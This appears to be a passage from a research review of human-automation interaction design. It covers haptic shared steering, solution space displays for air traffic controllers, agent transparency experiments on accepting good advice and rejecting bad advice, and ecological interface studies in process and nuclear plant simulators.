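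*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments to compare shared and traded control when the automation fails. Twenty-four people wore virtual reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. In every automated run, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist, as if its sensors had missed the rider, and gave no warning. Under shared control, the driver and the automation steered together throughout. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a slight torque (0.2 newton metres), and began to take over again once the driver eased off for more than a second.

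The more the driver's and the automation's forces opposed each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers commented that resistance from the wheel and mismatched intentions reduced their sense of control, while subtle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go increased it. George and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence for their method of measuring control, because the participants were few and mostly young people from one university. The drivers were right to feel misunderstood, since the automation was steering at a motorcyclist, and a driver who felt perfectly in tune with it would have been in danger. Designing to minimise conflict on the wheel could therefore hide a signal that the driver needs.

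That signal is also ambiguous. The wheel pulls against the driver both when the automation has missed a motorcyclist and when it has detected one that the driver hasn't seen. The force shows which way the automation is steering but not why, so the driver has to look at the road to find out which of them is wrong. Vreugdenhil's *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* explores adding a visual display to the haptic guidance, which could in principle show which obstacles the automation has taken into account.

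*Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) uses the same forces, through haptic shared control, to teach advanced driving skills on a simulated racetrack. Such teaching fails if drivers come to depend on the guidance. The study's 48 participants were not typical drivers, since 37 had driven a race car or go-kart and 32 had taken part in earlier tests related to shared control.

Lane-keeping systems that nudge the wheel are already on the market, but more ambitious versions have had little testing on the road. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (2020) found that researchers usually tested shared control in driving simulators and rarely in real vehicles. Simulators are the right place for dangerous tests, such as steering people toward motorcyclists, but they can't show whether a driver still pays attention to a gentle pull on the wheel after a year of commuting.

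## How can a display show every safe action instead of one recommendation?

A driver can feel from the pull of a steering wheel which way the automation would turn, but not which other directions would be safe. An air traffic controller has the same problem when a computer recommends turning an aircraft 15 degrees to the left. Even if the advice is good, it doesn't show the controller whether 10 degrees would be enough or whether a right turn would also work.

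Researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed displays that show the whole *solution space*, the set of actions that satisfy all current constraints, and leave the choice to the air traffic controller. One of these, the *solution space diagram*, is a ring around an aircraft on the radar screen. Each point in the ring stands for a heading and a speed, and shading covers the combinations that would bring the aircraft too close to another aircraft.

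### Drawing the unsafe velocities

Controllers of cruising aircraft normally have to keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km, and all distances below are in nautical miles.) Suppose aircraft A and B are at the same height, d miles apart, and the controller wants to know which velocities would take A within 5 miles of B. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, trace the diagram's answer to *velocity obstacles*, a method that robots use to avoid moving objects. It takes four steps:

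1. Treat B as standing still. Seen from B, A moves at its own velocity minus B's, its *relative velocity*.
2. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and two lines from A that just touch it. A will enter the circle if its relative velocity points into the cone between these lines. Each line makes an angle of arcsin(5/d) with the direct line from A to B, because the radius and the distance d are the opposite side and the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle.
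3. Convert the cone into velocities for A. A's own velocity is its relative velocity plus B's velocity, so the whole cone shifts by B's velocity.
4. Discard all velocities below A's minimum speed or above its maximum. What remains of the cone is a *conflict zone* inside the ring.

A line from the centre of the ring shows A's current velocity. If the line ends inside a conflict zone, the controller can drag it to a clear part of the ring. Each nearby aircraft adds its own zone, and A can safely use any heading and speed that no zone covers.

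The head-on case shows how quickly the options shrink. If A and B fly straight at each other at the same speed V, A's relative velocity is 2V, pointing at B. If A then turns by an angle ψ, the relative velocity has a forward part of V(1 + cos ψ) and a sideways part of V sin ψ. The tangent of its new angle is

sin ψ / (1 + cos ψ) = tan(ψ/2)

so the relative velocity turns only half as far as the aircraft does. To get out of the cone, A has to turn by 2 arcsin(5/d). The last column of the table assumes that both aircraft fly at 450 knots (nautical miles an hour) and neither turns.

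| Distance apart | Half-angle of the cone | Turn needed | Time until they are 5 miles apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 miles | 7° | 14° | 2 min 20 s |
| 20 miles | 14.5° | 29° | 1 min |
| 10 miles | 30° | 60° | 20 s |

A controller who waits two minutes, from the first row to the last, needs a turn about four times as large. On the diagram, the conflict zone widens as the aircraft approach each other. The controller can see that changing speed won't help, because the zone covers A's present heading from its slowest speed to its fastest. If the aircraft were 40 miles apart and about to cross at right angles, A could instead keep its heading and slow to about 350 knots, provided the ring extends that low.

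At short range, the edge of the zone makes some unsafe turns look safe, because the geometry assumes that A turns instantly and that B keeps flying straight. At 450 knots, an aircraft banked at 30 degrees takes about 43 seconds to turn through 60 degrees, more than twice the time available in the last row.

### Waypoints, arrival times and heights

A controller who turns an aircraft away from traffic must also get it back on its route. *Solution Space Concept* (Klomp, Riegman and colleagues, 2019) describes displays for rerouting an aircraft that must reach a fixed point at an agreed time. The controller places an intermediate waypoint, and the aircraft flies through it to the fixed point, speeding up to make up for the longer path.

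Suppose the fixed point is 120 miles ahead and the aircraft is due there in 16 minutes. Flying straight, it needs to average 450 knots. If its maximum speed is 480 knots, it can cover 128 miles in that time. The waypoints that make the two legs total 128 miles form an ellipse, with the aircraft at one focus and the fixed point at the other. Halfway along the route, the ellipse extends √(64² − 60²), or about 22 miles, to each side, so only 8 extra miles of flying give the controller quite a lot of room. The computer checks possible waypoints inside the ellipse against the predicted paths of other traffic, and marks in red those that would lead to a loss of separation.

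A second panel keeps the route fixed and plots time against the distance left to fly, so the slope of the selected aircraft's line shows its speed. Other traffic appears as red zones. Traffic whose zone lies below the line will cross the route before the selected aircraft passes, and traffic whose zone lies above it will cross afterward. A third panel does the same for height. The panels are linked, so allowing a later arrival also enlarges the ellipse.

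A European project called PHARE tried this before the Delft researchers. In the late 1990s, it first set out to give controllers automatic solutions to conflicts, but controllers opposed the idea. The project then built the Highly Interactive Problem Solver (HIPS), which marked zones to avoid along an aircraft's planned route. As Klomp and colleagues recount, the zones didn't always match controllers' views of how serious a problem was. They were also sometimes inconsistent with the project's separate conflict detector, which made controllers distrust the zones.

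Novices using the rerouting ellipse often chose waypoints that kept the detour short but left little room for later disturbances. Expert controllers left larger margins, partly because they didn't trust the display alone. The researchers then added an amber buffer around the red zones, and in a follow-up experiment novices' solutions became more like the experts'. A display that makes every action outside the 5-mile limit look equally safe can evidently encourage people to work too close to that limit.

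Klomp and colleagues also report that controllers need a lot of training before they understand these displays and use them fully. It is less clear whether the displays make good training tools, since *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* found no significant benefit for students' final performance on an ordinary radar screen.

### Catching bad advice

A controller who can see all the safe options should also be better at judging a computer's recommendation. In 2017, Clark Borst, who helped develop the diagram, and colleagues at Delft published an experiment that tested whether people could use it to spot advice based on bad data.

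The bad data came from aircraft that broadcast their own positions. Field studies had found that these reports could differ from radar by up to 7.5 miles. In the experiment, the radar screen used radar positions, while the conflict zones used the broadcasts. Suppose B is 20 miles from A, flying at right angles to the line between them, and its reported position is 7.5 miles behind its true one. The cone then points about 21 degrees to one side of B. About three-quarters of the directions it should cover look safe, and a computer using the same data could recommend one of them.

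A careful user can detect this, because the conflict zone no longer points towards the aircraft that causes it. That is fairly easy with two aircraft but much harder with eleven, when many zones overlap. Distance also makes the error harder to detect, because at 50 miles the same error moves the cone by less than 9 degrees.

Borst's group tried to help by making the links between zones and aircraft explicit. Clicking on a conflict zone highlighted the aircraft causing it, and moving the mouse over an aircraft highlighted its zone. These are means-ends links because they connect a constraint with the object that produces it. Eight of the sixteen participants had the links. All sixteen were students or staff at Delft who already knew the diagram, and none was a professional controller.

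The participants supervised an automated system that gave four pieces of advice in each three-minute run. They could accept or reject each one, and if they did neither within 30 seconds, the system carried it out. In runs with a fault, one aircraft reported its position as 7.5 miles behind its true position, and three of the four pieces of advice were wrong. Participants knew that position errors could occur, but not how many aircraft would have one or what kind of error to expect. They thought aloud, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if the participant identified the aircraft and explained the error.

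Participants with explicit links diagnosed the fault significantly more often in the more complex traffic (p = 0.046), but the difference was not significant in the simpler traffic. The evidence is modest because the groups were small, the result only just reached significance, and the researchers tested many other measures. But the result fits the purpose of the links, since tracing a zone to its aircraft by eye is hardest when there are many zones and aircraft.

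The links did not significantly affect how often people accepted or rejected advice, and both groups accepted much of the bad advice. Some had misdiagnosed the fault, thinking the reported position was off to one side of the aircraft's track when it was behind the aircraft on its track. They considered the advice inefficient but not dangerous, so they accepted it and adjusted the result by hand. They then had to intervene again when the real problem appeared.

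However, ten of the sixteen participants, including most of the group with the links, tried to get manual control of as many aircraft as possible. The simulator let them control an aircraft by hand only after they had accepted or rejected advice for it. They examined the traffic in advance, clicked "accept" to unlock an aircraft, and then flew it their own way. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button, which may have made it more convenient. Their clicks are therefore weak evidence of whether they believed the advice.

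### More insight, less compliance

In simple traffic with a fault, people with explicit links opened more diagrams and took longer to respond, although the researchers had expected the links to make supervision more efficient. They could see other solutions, including some that involved aircraft the simulator wouldn't let them control, which frustrated several participants. To work around this, some steered an aircraft into the conflict zone of a distant one, planning to resolve the new conflict later.

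Borst and colleagues concluded that showing people all the safe actions makes them better able to judge whether the computer's choice is sound, but also more likely to prefer another one.

A supervisor should disagree with wrong advice, but disagreeing with advice that is one of several good options takes time and attention. In the runs without a fault, participants gave about 55% more commands than they needed to, even though all the advice was correct. This can't all be due to the explicit links, because the group with the links gave fewer commands in total than the group without them, though the difference was not significant. Both groups had the diagram, so the experiment can't show how much of the urge to take over came from seeing the solution space.

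Reworking the automation's solutions is a bigger problem if the automation is supposed to let one controller handle more traffic than they could alone. A controller who reworks every solution saves no effort, and changing one aircraft's path may mean the solutions for others no longer work. Hiding the alternatives would probably make controllers follow the advice more often, including when it is bad.

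### Advice that matches the controller's own strategy

Another option is to change the advice instead of the display. Carl Westin, Borst and Brian Hilburn proposed that automation should solve problems the way the individual controller would, a property they call *strategic conformance*. If the computer recommends what the controller was already inclined to do, the controller has less reason to object when shown the alternatives.

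In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) gave 16 professional controllers advice that was sometimes a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. The controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. They still rejected 61 of the 256 replays, or nearly a quarter, according to TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*.

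To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. The nine trainees accepted 77.8% of advice in their own style and 66.7% of advice in a colleague's style. There were 18 pieces of advice of each kind, so the difference was only two pieces, and it was not significant. The five experienced controllers accepted 95% of advice in either style, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

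The follow-up also showed that a controller's strategy is hard to identify. Each participant solved the same right-angled conflict between two aircraft four times. Judged by which aircraft passed behind the other, seven people were consistent, always sending the first aircraft behind the second. But when asked for their preferred solution, nobody described this one, and four people described the reverse. Judged instead by whether they steered the aircraft they were handling behind or in front of the other, all the experienced controllers were consistent. A computer trained on the wrong pattern could faithfully copy a controller's past actions and still give advice the controller found strange.

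The trainees also tried two versions of the solution space diagram. One showed the conflict zones only at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed them at every speed it could fly. Trainees found the full version more cluttered, but said it helped them understand the reasons for the advice. The choice of version made no difference to how much advice they accepted.

Westin, Borst and colleagues later ran a larger test, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They analysed data from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, who received advice that matched their individual preferences, advice that matched the group's preferences, and advice from a program that optimised the solution without considering anyone's preferences. The advice appeared as a line showing the new heading, alone, with the solution space diagram, or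 with both the diagram and a written explanation.

In one scenario in Italy, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice based on their own solutions, but in one scenario in Sweden, they strongly preferred the personal advice. The optimised program also differed between the two countries. In Italy it suggested small, early turns that kept aircraft about 7 miles apart, while in Sweden it acted later and aimed for more than 10 miles. The personal advice only approximated how controllers worked, because the researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller. They built the advice by hand from patterns in six earlier solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions.

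Showing controllers more of the reasoning had no overall effect on how they responded, though the results leaned towards less acceptance. The effect seemed to depend on how much separation a controller liked to keep. Controllers whose usual margins were close to the optimised advice generally responded as well or better when they could see more of the reasoning, while those with different margins generally responded worse, presumably because they could see exactly how the computer's choice differed from theirs.

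This makes the dilemma look less like a fault in the display. Westin and colleagues conclude that judging such information by whether it increases acceptance is misleading, because its purpose is to help people decide whether the advice suits the situation. By that standard, the information succeeds when a controller understands the advice and rejects it for a good reason.

Matching advice to the person also has drawbacks. Westin, Borst and Hilburn concede that it can reproduce a controller's mistakes, and point out that controllers hand traffic over to one another, which is easier if everyone works in similar ways. They suggest introducing new automation with closely matched advice and then gradually letting the advice differ as trust grows, so that controllers can learn better solutions. This might well work, but the trust controllers develop in advice that matches their own solutions is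 weak evidence that they should trust advice that differs.

### LORD at Maastricht

A display based on this research is now in everyday use at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day in some of Europe's busiest airspace. The centre introduced the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD) in March 2024. According to TU Delft (2024), the centre's earlier software could identify possible conflicts, but controllers had to find solutions themselves. LORD shows them the safe and unsafe actions graphically, and they can adjust it to their own preferences. Zou and colleagues say it uses the same concept as the solution space diagram.

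TU Delft says LORD lets controllers make faster and more intuitive decisions, but gives no measurements. LORD's adoption shows that a busy control centre considered the idea practical, which matters because controllers have rejected many earlier tools. It doesn't show that the airspace is safer, or that controllers catch more faulty advice, since LORD supports people who are making their own decisions.

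Maastricht has also been exploring more automation. In a keynote presentation, Santurbano described a project called ARGOS that would propose conflict-free paths to controllers and might later carry out some of their tasks. The Delft researchers are working with the centre on software that would let a controller delegate some of the traffic to a "digital colleague". Controllers would then have to supervise decisions as well as make them, as the participants in the 2017 experiment did.

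### A planner that searches the same space

The rerouting ellipse allows only one intermediate waypoint at a time, which keeps it simple but may not be enough in heavy traffic. Zou and colleagues therefore built an algorithm that plans routes with several waypoints by searching the kind of space that the displays show. They hope controllers will find its routes easier to understand than those of a planner that works differently.

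The algorithm places a grid of possible waypoints over the airspace and finds those the aircraft could fly straight to without a conflict or too sharp a turn. It then repeats the calculation from one of those waypoints, using the standard A* search method to explore the routes with the least expected delay first. One version finds the blocked waypoints by drawing conflict zones like those in HIPS. A controller could use the same zones to see why the aircraft can't fly a particular leg.

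In simulations of Dutch airspace with waypoints 5 miles apart and up to five per route, the fastest version took 3.69 milliseconds on average, so a controller could try out changes and see new routes almost immediately. The zone method succeeded 98.52% of the time, compared with 99.67% for a slower method that calculates the closest distance between each pair of aircraft. When the researchers allowed only one intermediate waypoint, success rates fell considerably as traffic increased, so the extra waypoints seem useful.

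These results assume that aircraft stay at one height, fly at a constant speed, turn instantly and follow their predicted paths exactly. Zou and colleagues suggest a larger separation margin to allow for turns and uncertainty, though this causes some delay.

They did not test whether users find the routes easier to understand. The conflict zones could show a controller why a direct route is blocked, but not why the planner chose one clear route over another. The zones also change after each waypoint, because the aircraft is in a new place at a later time. A controller checking a route with five waypoints might therefore have to look at six pictures of the zones, one for each leg, and this would limit the speed of the decision more than the planner's few milliseconds.

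## How much should a display say about an agent's goals, reasons and confidence?

A controller needs facts about the planner as well as the airspace to understand why the planner chose one clear route over another. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out which facts a display should give so that an operator can understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

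An ecological display, by contrast, shows the work domain on which the agent acts. The two approaches show many of the same things, because most of an agent's reasons are facts about the work domain. They differ most when the agent is wrong. Suppose a drone has 20 litres of fuel, but the planning agent's records list 30, and the agent proposes a flight that needs 25. A display of the agent's reasoning would show a sensible plan with 5 litres to spare. A display of the work domain would show that the drone doesn't have enough fuel, but not why the agent proposed the flight. An operator who sees both can tell that the agent has the wrong fuel figure.

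### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues based their transparency model on Mica Endsley's theory of *situation awareness*, in which people first perceive the elements of a situation, then understand what they mean together, and then project what will happen next. The model similarly divides facts about an agent into three levels. Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints and affordances it took into account. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

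For example, a harbour's security team with two drones wants to look at an unidentified boat in fog. The agent recommends drone B even though drone A is closer.

| Level | What the display adds | A mistake the operator could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Drone B will fly this route and film the boat. | The commander wanted the drone to follow the boat, not just film it. |
| 2. Reasons | Drone A is closer but has no infrared camera. | A technician fitted one to drone A this morning. |
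| 3. Predictions and uncertainty | Drone B should arrive in 9 minutes and return with 15% of its fuel, but fog may slow it down. | The fog is getting thicker, so 15% is too small a margin. |

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information that an operator may not always need. They suggest that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, noted that nobody had tested this.

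Chen and colleagues also warn against expecting transparency to increase trust. If an agent is unreliable, an operator who learns more about it should trust it less. Experiments therefore need to measure both how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, since a display that led people to accept all advice would score perfectly on the first measure.

### Choosing between two plans

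Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, measured both. Participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a plan and offered a second choice. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight missions with each display, outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, made the recommendation wrong.

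The simplest display showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The most detailed display also showed what the agent was uncertain about by making a wedge or vehicle icon see-through and adding a line of text, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." The percentages below come from Bhaskara's account.

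| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

A participant who accepted every recommendation would have chosen the right plan 62.5% of the time. Based on the rates in the table, participants chose correctly about 68%, 80% and 86% of the time. They took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and reported no higher workload. The uncertainty information helped mostly when the recommendation was bad. It may have prompted participants to check the agent's plan against the messages they had received.

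In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants did a similar task, defending a base with a mixed team of vehicles. Greater transparency again made their use of the agent more accurate, without slowing them down or adding to their workload. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an earlier evaluation of an interface based on the same model, found that performance improved when the display showed uncertainty, but people seemed to find the interface less usable. Designers who relied on users' ratings might therefore remove information that improves performance.

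Adding information can also backfire. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent recommended route changes. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer bad recommendations than when it gave none. When it also stated how long ago it had received the report, the benefit disappeared. A careful operator would want to know the report's age, but the display left participants to work out what it implied for the recommendation.

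### When reasons make people agree

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that showing people more of an automated adviser's reasoning helped them accept good advice but didn't help them reject bad advice. In the study, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles every time. The adviser recommended one and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, participants saw only how much weight the adviser gave to travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. In the other half, they also saw bar graphs of its scores for each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered.

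Participants accepted 91% of the good recommendations with the graphs and about 86% without them. They also made correct decisions about a second faster with the graphs, in 10.7 seconds on average. But they rejected bad recommendations at almost the same rate, 73% with the graphs and 72% without, even though the graphs contained the evidence they needed. If the adviser had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for instance, the map showed a rain symbol but the graph did not. Some participants may have taken the graphs as a sign that the adviser had been thorough, without checking the details.

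Still, the graphs helped overall. In 20 practice missions without an adviser, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time. With the adviser, their rates work out to about 83% without the graphs and 87% with them. The practice came first, so the comparison is rough, but the adviser seems to have helped little unless it showed its reasons.

About half the participants also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The labels were accurate but didn't improve performance overall. When the adviser was highly confident, people accepted more of its good recommendations (91% versus 87%) but rejected fewer of its bad ones (64% versus 74%). Tatasciore and colleagues had thought low confidence might prompt people to study the graphs and find the mistake. They found no sign of this, as the labels had much the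 same effect on accuracy with or without the graphs.

An earlier experiment with pilots, by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, did find that confidence information reduced overreliance on automated advice about icing. But low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by simply rejecting it. A confidence label seems most useful when it is extreme enough for people to decide from the label alone.

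In another experiment, reported in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but people checked the automation less and no longer took extra time over risky missions. The paper describes less checking and faster decisions as benefits, and they would be if the automation were nearly always right. But an operator who stops checking because an explanation looks thorough will miss the occasional serious mistake.

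One possible remedy is to give people the information without a recommendation, as the solution space diagram does. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this in another vehicle task, varying the amount of information and whether it came with a recommendation. Without a recommendation, participants better judged whether the system's information was accurate, but they made less accurate choices overall. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and the result counts against assuming that people will do better if a display leaves the decision to them.

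### What the reviews find

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 controlled experiments. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, this and other reviews show that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their workload. However, after statistically combining ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

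These conclusions are compatible, because transparency can help in some cases without helping on average. The average may be of little use to a designer, because "more transparency" means different things in different experiments. Uncertainty messages and the time of a report both count as more transparency, but the messages helped people reject bad advice in Mercado's study, while the report time cancelled out an earlier gain in Wright's.

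The results also depend on the person and the situation. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), transparency made participants' use of advice more accurate only if they were relatively good at controlling their attention. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports that transparency helped both people who had 25 seconds to decide and people who had 12, but didn't make up for the harm of the shorter deadline. Many of these experiments used students who had a single task and had used the automation for an hour or two, so the results are weak evidence about professionals who work with the same system for years.

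### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. In two of them, the displays showed how the automation that acts on individual components works, such as the controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. Crews performed better with these displays, as the researchers had expected.

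In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures, which span many components, and separate agent displays showed what it was doing. The earlier benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution in applying the principle to automation that acts as an agent, the kind Chen and colleagues' model is for.

The failure has at least two possible explanations. Procedures may be harder to follow than a single controller, because an operator has to keep track of a sequence of steps and the reasons for their order. Alternatively, the separate displays may have caused the failure by giving crews another place to look. An experiment that put the same information about the procedures into the ordinary plant displays could help decide between these explanations. The second explanation would support the approach of ecological designers, who already want to show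 automation's effects in the plant displays.

### Reasons without sentences

A display can show an agent's reasons without text. Chen and colleagues describe how Ryan Kilgore and Martin Voshell applied ecological interface design to uncrewed vehicles. On their map, a vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner and more solid if its equipment suits the mission. In the harbour example, drone A would have a large, faded icon, and drone B a smaller, solid one. The operator could see at a glance that A is closer but unsuitable, which is the agent's reason for choosing B.

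They also proposed showing fuel as a grid of blocks, with a red line at the level where the vehicle has to refuel. The display colours in the blocks each plan would use. Suppose a drone has 20 blocks of fuel, its current patrol needs 8 and it must keep 6 in reserve. If the agent adds a flight that needs 7, only 5 will be left, and the coloured blocks will cross the line. The operator can see this without adding up the figures, and can also see whether the patrol or the new flight uses more fuel.

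FLEX-IT, a multi-vehicle interface by Gloria Calhoun and colleagues, draws a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan. The operator can therefore see which actions the automation is suggesting and which it is about to take. The operator can also redirect vehicles with a short, often spoken, command that starts a "play", a ready-made manoeuvre that the operator can then adjust. The map therefore supports directability as well as observability. Another design widens the margins around a predicted path when the agent is less confident that the vehicle will keep to it.

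A display for people who work beside a robot could draw the robot's path in the scene. For example, a headset could show a warehouse worker a line along the floor where the robot is about to drive, so the worker wouldn't have to match a map to the aisle. The line would show the robot's planned path, but not whether the robot has detected the worker.

Graphics like these are quick to read only if people know what each feature means, and designers don't use features consistently. A faded icon means an unsuitable vehicle in Kilgore and Voshell's design, but in Mercado's experiment a see-through icon meant uncertain information. An operator who moved from one display to the other could mistake a capable vehicle with an uncertain arrival time for one without the right camera. Chen and colleagues also criticise an icon that shows five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. It has too many combinations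 to remember, and two of them may differ in only one small detail.

Uncertainty is especially hard to draw well. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks slight, even though it cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100. In an air traffic experiment by Ellen Bass and colleagues, a graphic showing the range of uncertainty helped people more than the system's probability estimate did, whether or not the logic behind the estimate was shown. Adding the aircraft's projected paths to the graphic did not significantly improve accuracy further.

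### An agent that keeps its reasons in the background

The designers of Agent Mallard, an experimental air traffic control agent, have decided not to show its reasoning during routine work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Mallard is for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, looks for conflicts and tries solutions from a ranked list. After each attempt, it simulates the whole sector again, allowing for wind, slow pilot responses and loss of radio contact.

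Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other along the same route at the same height. Mallard prefers to move each one to the lane on its own left, which puts them in lanes 7 miles apart. Each aircraft should stay within a mile of the middle of its lane, so they will pass at least 5 miles apart. If this causes no new conflict, Mallard accepts it without checking whether another solution would be more efficient.

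For training and testing, Kent and colleagues propose detailed displays that would let controllers inspect each aircraft's plan and replay how Mallard classified a conflict and chose a solution. The display for live traffic would show only the proposed paths, the points where Mallard is expected to issue instructions, the instructions ready for approval, and any conflicts with suggested solutions. Reasons would appear only if a controller asked for them, because the designers think showing so much detail by default would be a needless burden.

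In Chen and colleagues' terms, this display shows the agent's goals, its actions and some of its predictions, but not its reasoning. That is close to what they suggested for an operator who is short of time. However, the display's listed contents don't include uncertainty, which helped people most with bad recommendations in Mercado's experiment. Mallard's simulations already produce the data needed to show it. The display could draw wider margins around the paths of a plan that only just stays safe in all the simulated winds than around those of a plan with plenty of room.

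*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lists explanation on demand as a standard design option. Its weakness is that people have to suspect a problem before they ask. The crew of Air Inter 148 didn't question their descent because they thought they knew what the autopilot was doing. If Mallard can't find a safe solution, it alerts the controller and moves the aircraft to free altitudes as a stopgap. The controller then has to take over the hardest conflicts, perhaps without having looked at the agent's reasoning for weeks.

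Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both kinds of display but have not yet tested how well they work for controllers. In walkthroughs, UK controllers found Mallard's reasoning broadly familiar, so they may be able to guess its reasons from the path, which favours hiding them. If the designers are right, controllers with the minimal display should catch as many bad plans as those who always see the reasons, and have more attention left for the traffic. Supporters of fuller transparency would expect controllers with the minimal display to miss some bad plans that the others catch, and would point out that the extra information hasn't added to workload in most experiments. Ecological designers would expect a picture of the constraints, such as the conflict zones, to matter more than whether the reasons are shown, although such pictures can also lead controllers to rework good solutions.

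An experiment to separate these predictions would have to include plans that look safe but rest on a false assumption. Suppose Mallard's plan assumes that an aircraft will climb at 2,000 feet a minute, but the aircraft is heavy and can climb at only 1,000. The proposed paths would look safe because they come from the same simulation as the plan. A list of reasons would help only if it included the assumed rate of climb, and conflict zones would help only if the display calculated them from better data than Mallard's.

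## Do operators perform better with these displays, and what happens when sensors fail?

Ecological interface design began in process control, and most experiments on it come from that field. In one of the longest, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had students run DURESS II, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs, for six months. One group used an ecological display. The other used a piping and instrumentation diagram, a more traditional format that shows the plant's components and their readings. Both groups had to start the plant, adjust it, shut it down and deal with routine and non-routine faults.

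According to *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, people with the ecological display generally detected faults sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster. Individuals differed a lot, so performance depended on much more than the display. The result is more convincing because the study was long enough for both groups to get used to their displays.

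However, DURESS II has only twelve controls, and the students had no habits to unlearn. A power station is far more complicated, and its operators already know their displays well.

### Licensed operators

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested six licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant identical to the one where the crews worked. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the researchers scored only the turbine operator in each crew.

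They compared three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's original wall panels on a computer screen. For the advanced set, process experts added some configural graphics and small trend charts to the same diagrams. The third set was ecological.

Each crew worked through two scenarios with each set, one with a problem that plant procedures covered and one with a problem they did not. The first alarm came five to ten minutes into each scenario, which then continued for another 30 to 40 minutes. A process expert watched and awarded points for actions that experts had listed beforehand as the best response.

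Averaged over all the scenarios, the choice of display made no significant difference. The ecological displays had a clear advantage in only one situation:

| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedures cover the problem** | Little difference | Little difference |
| **No procedure covers it** | Ecological displays better than both others | Little difference |

Vicente and Rasmussen would have predicted part of this, since they designed the method for unanticipated events. But they would also have expected an advantage after the alarm, when operators had to work out what to do without a procedure. That advantage may have been absent because all three sets used the same alarm displays, which could have shown operators where to look.

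Catherine Burns and colleagues analysed operators' situation awareness in the same experiment and similarly found that the ecological displays improved it only when operators couldn't rely on procedures.

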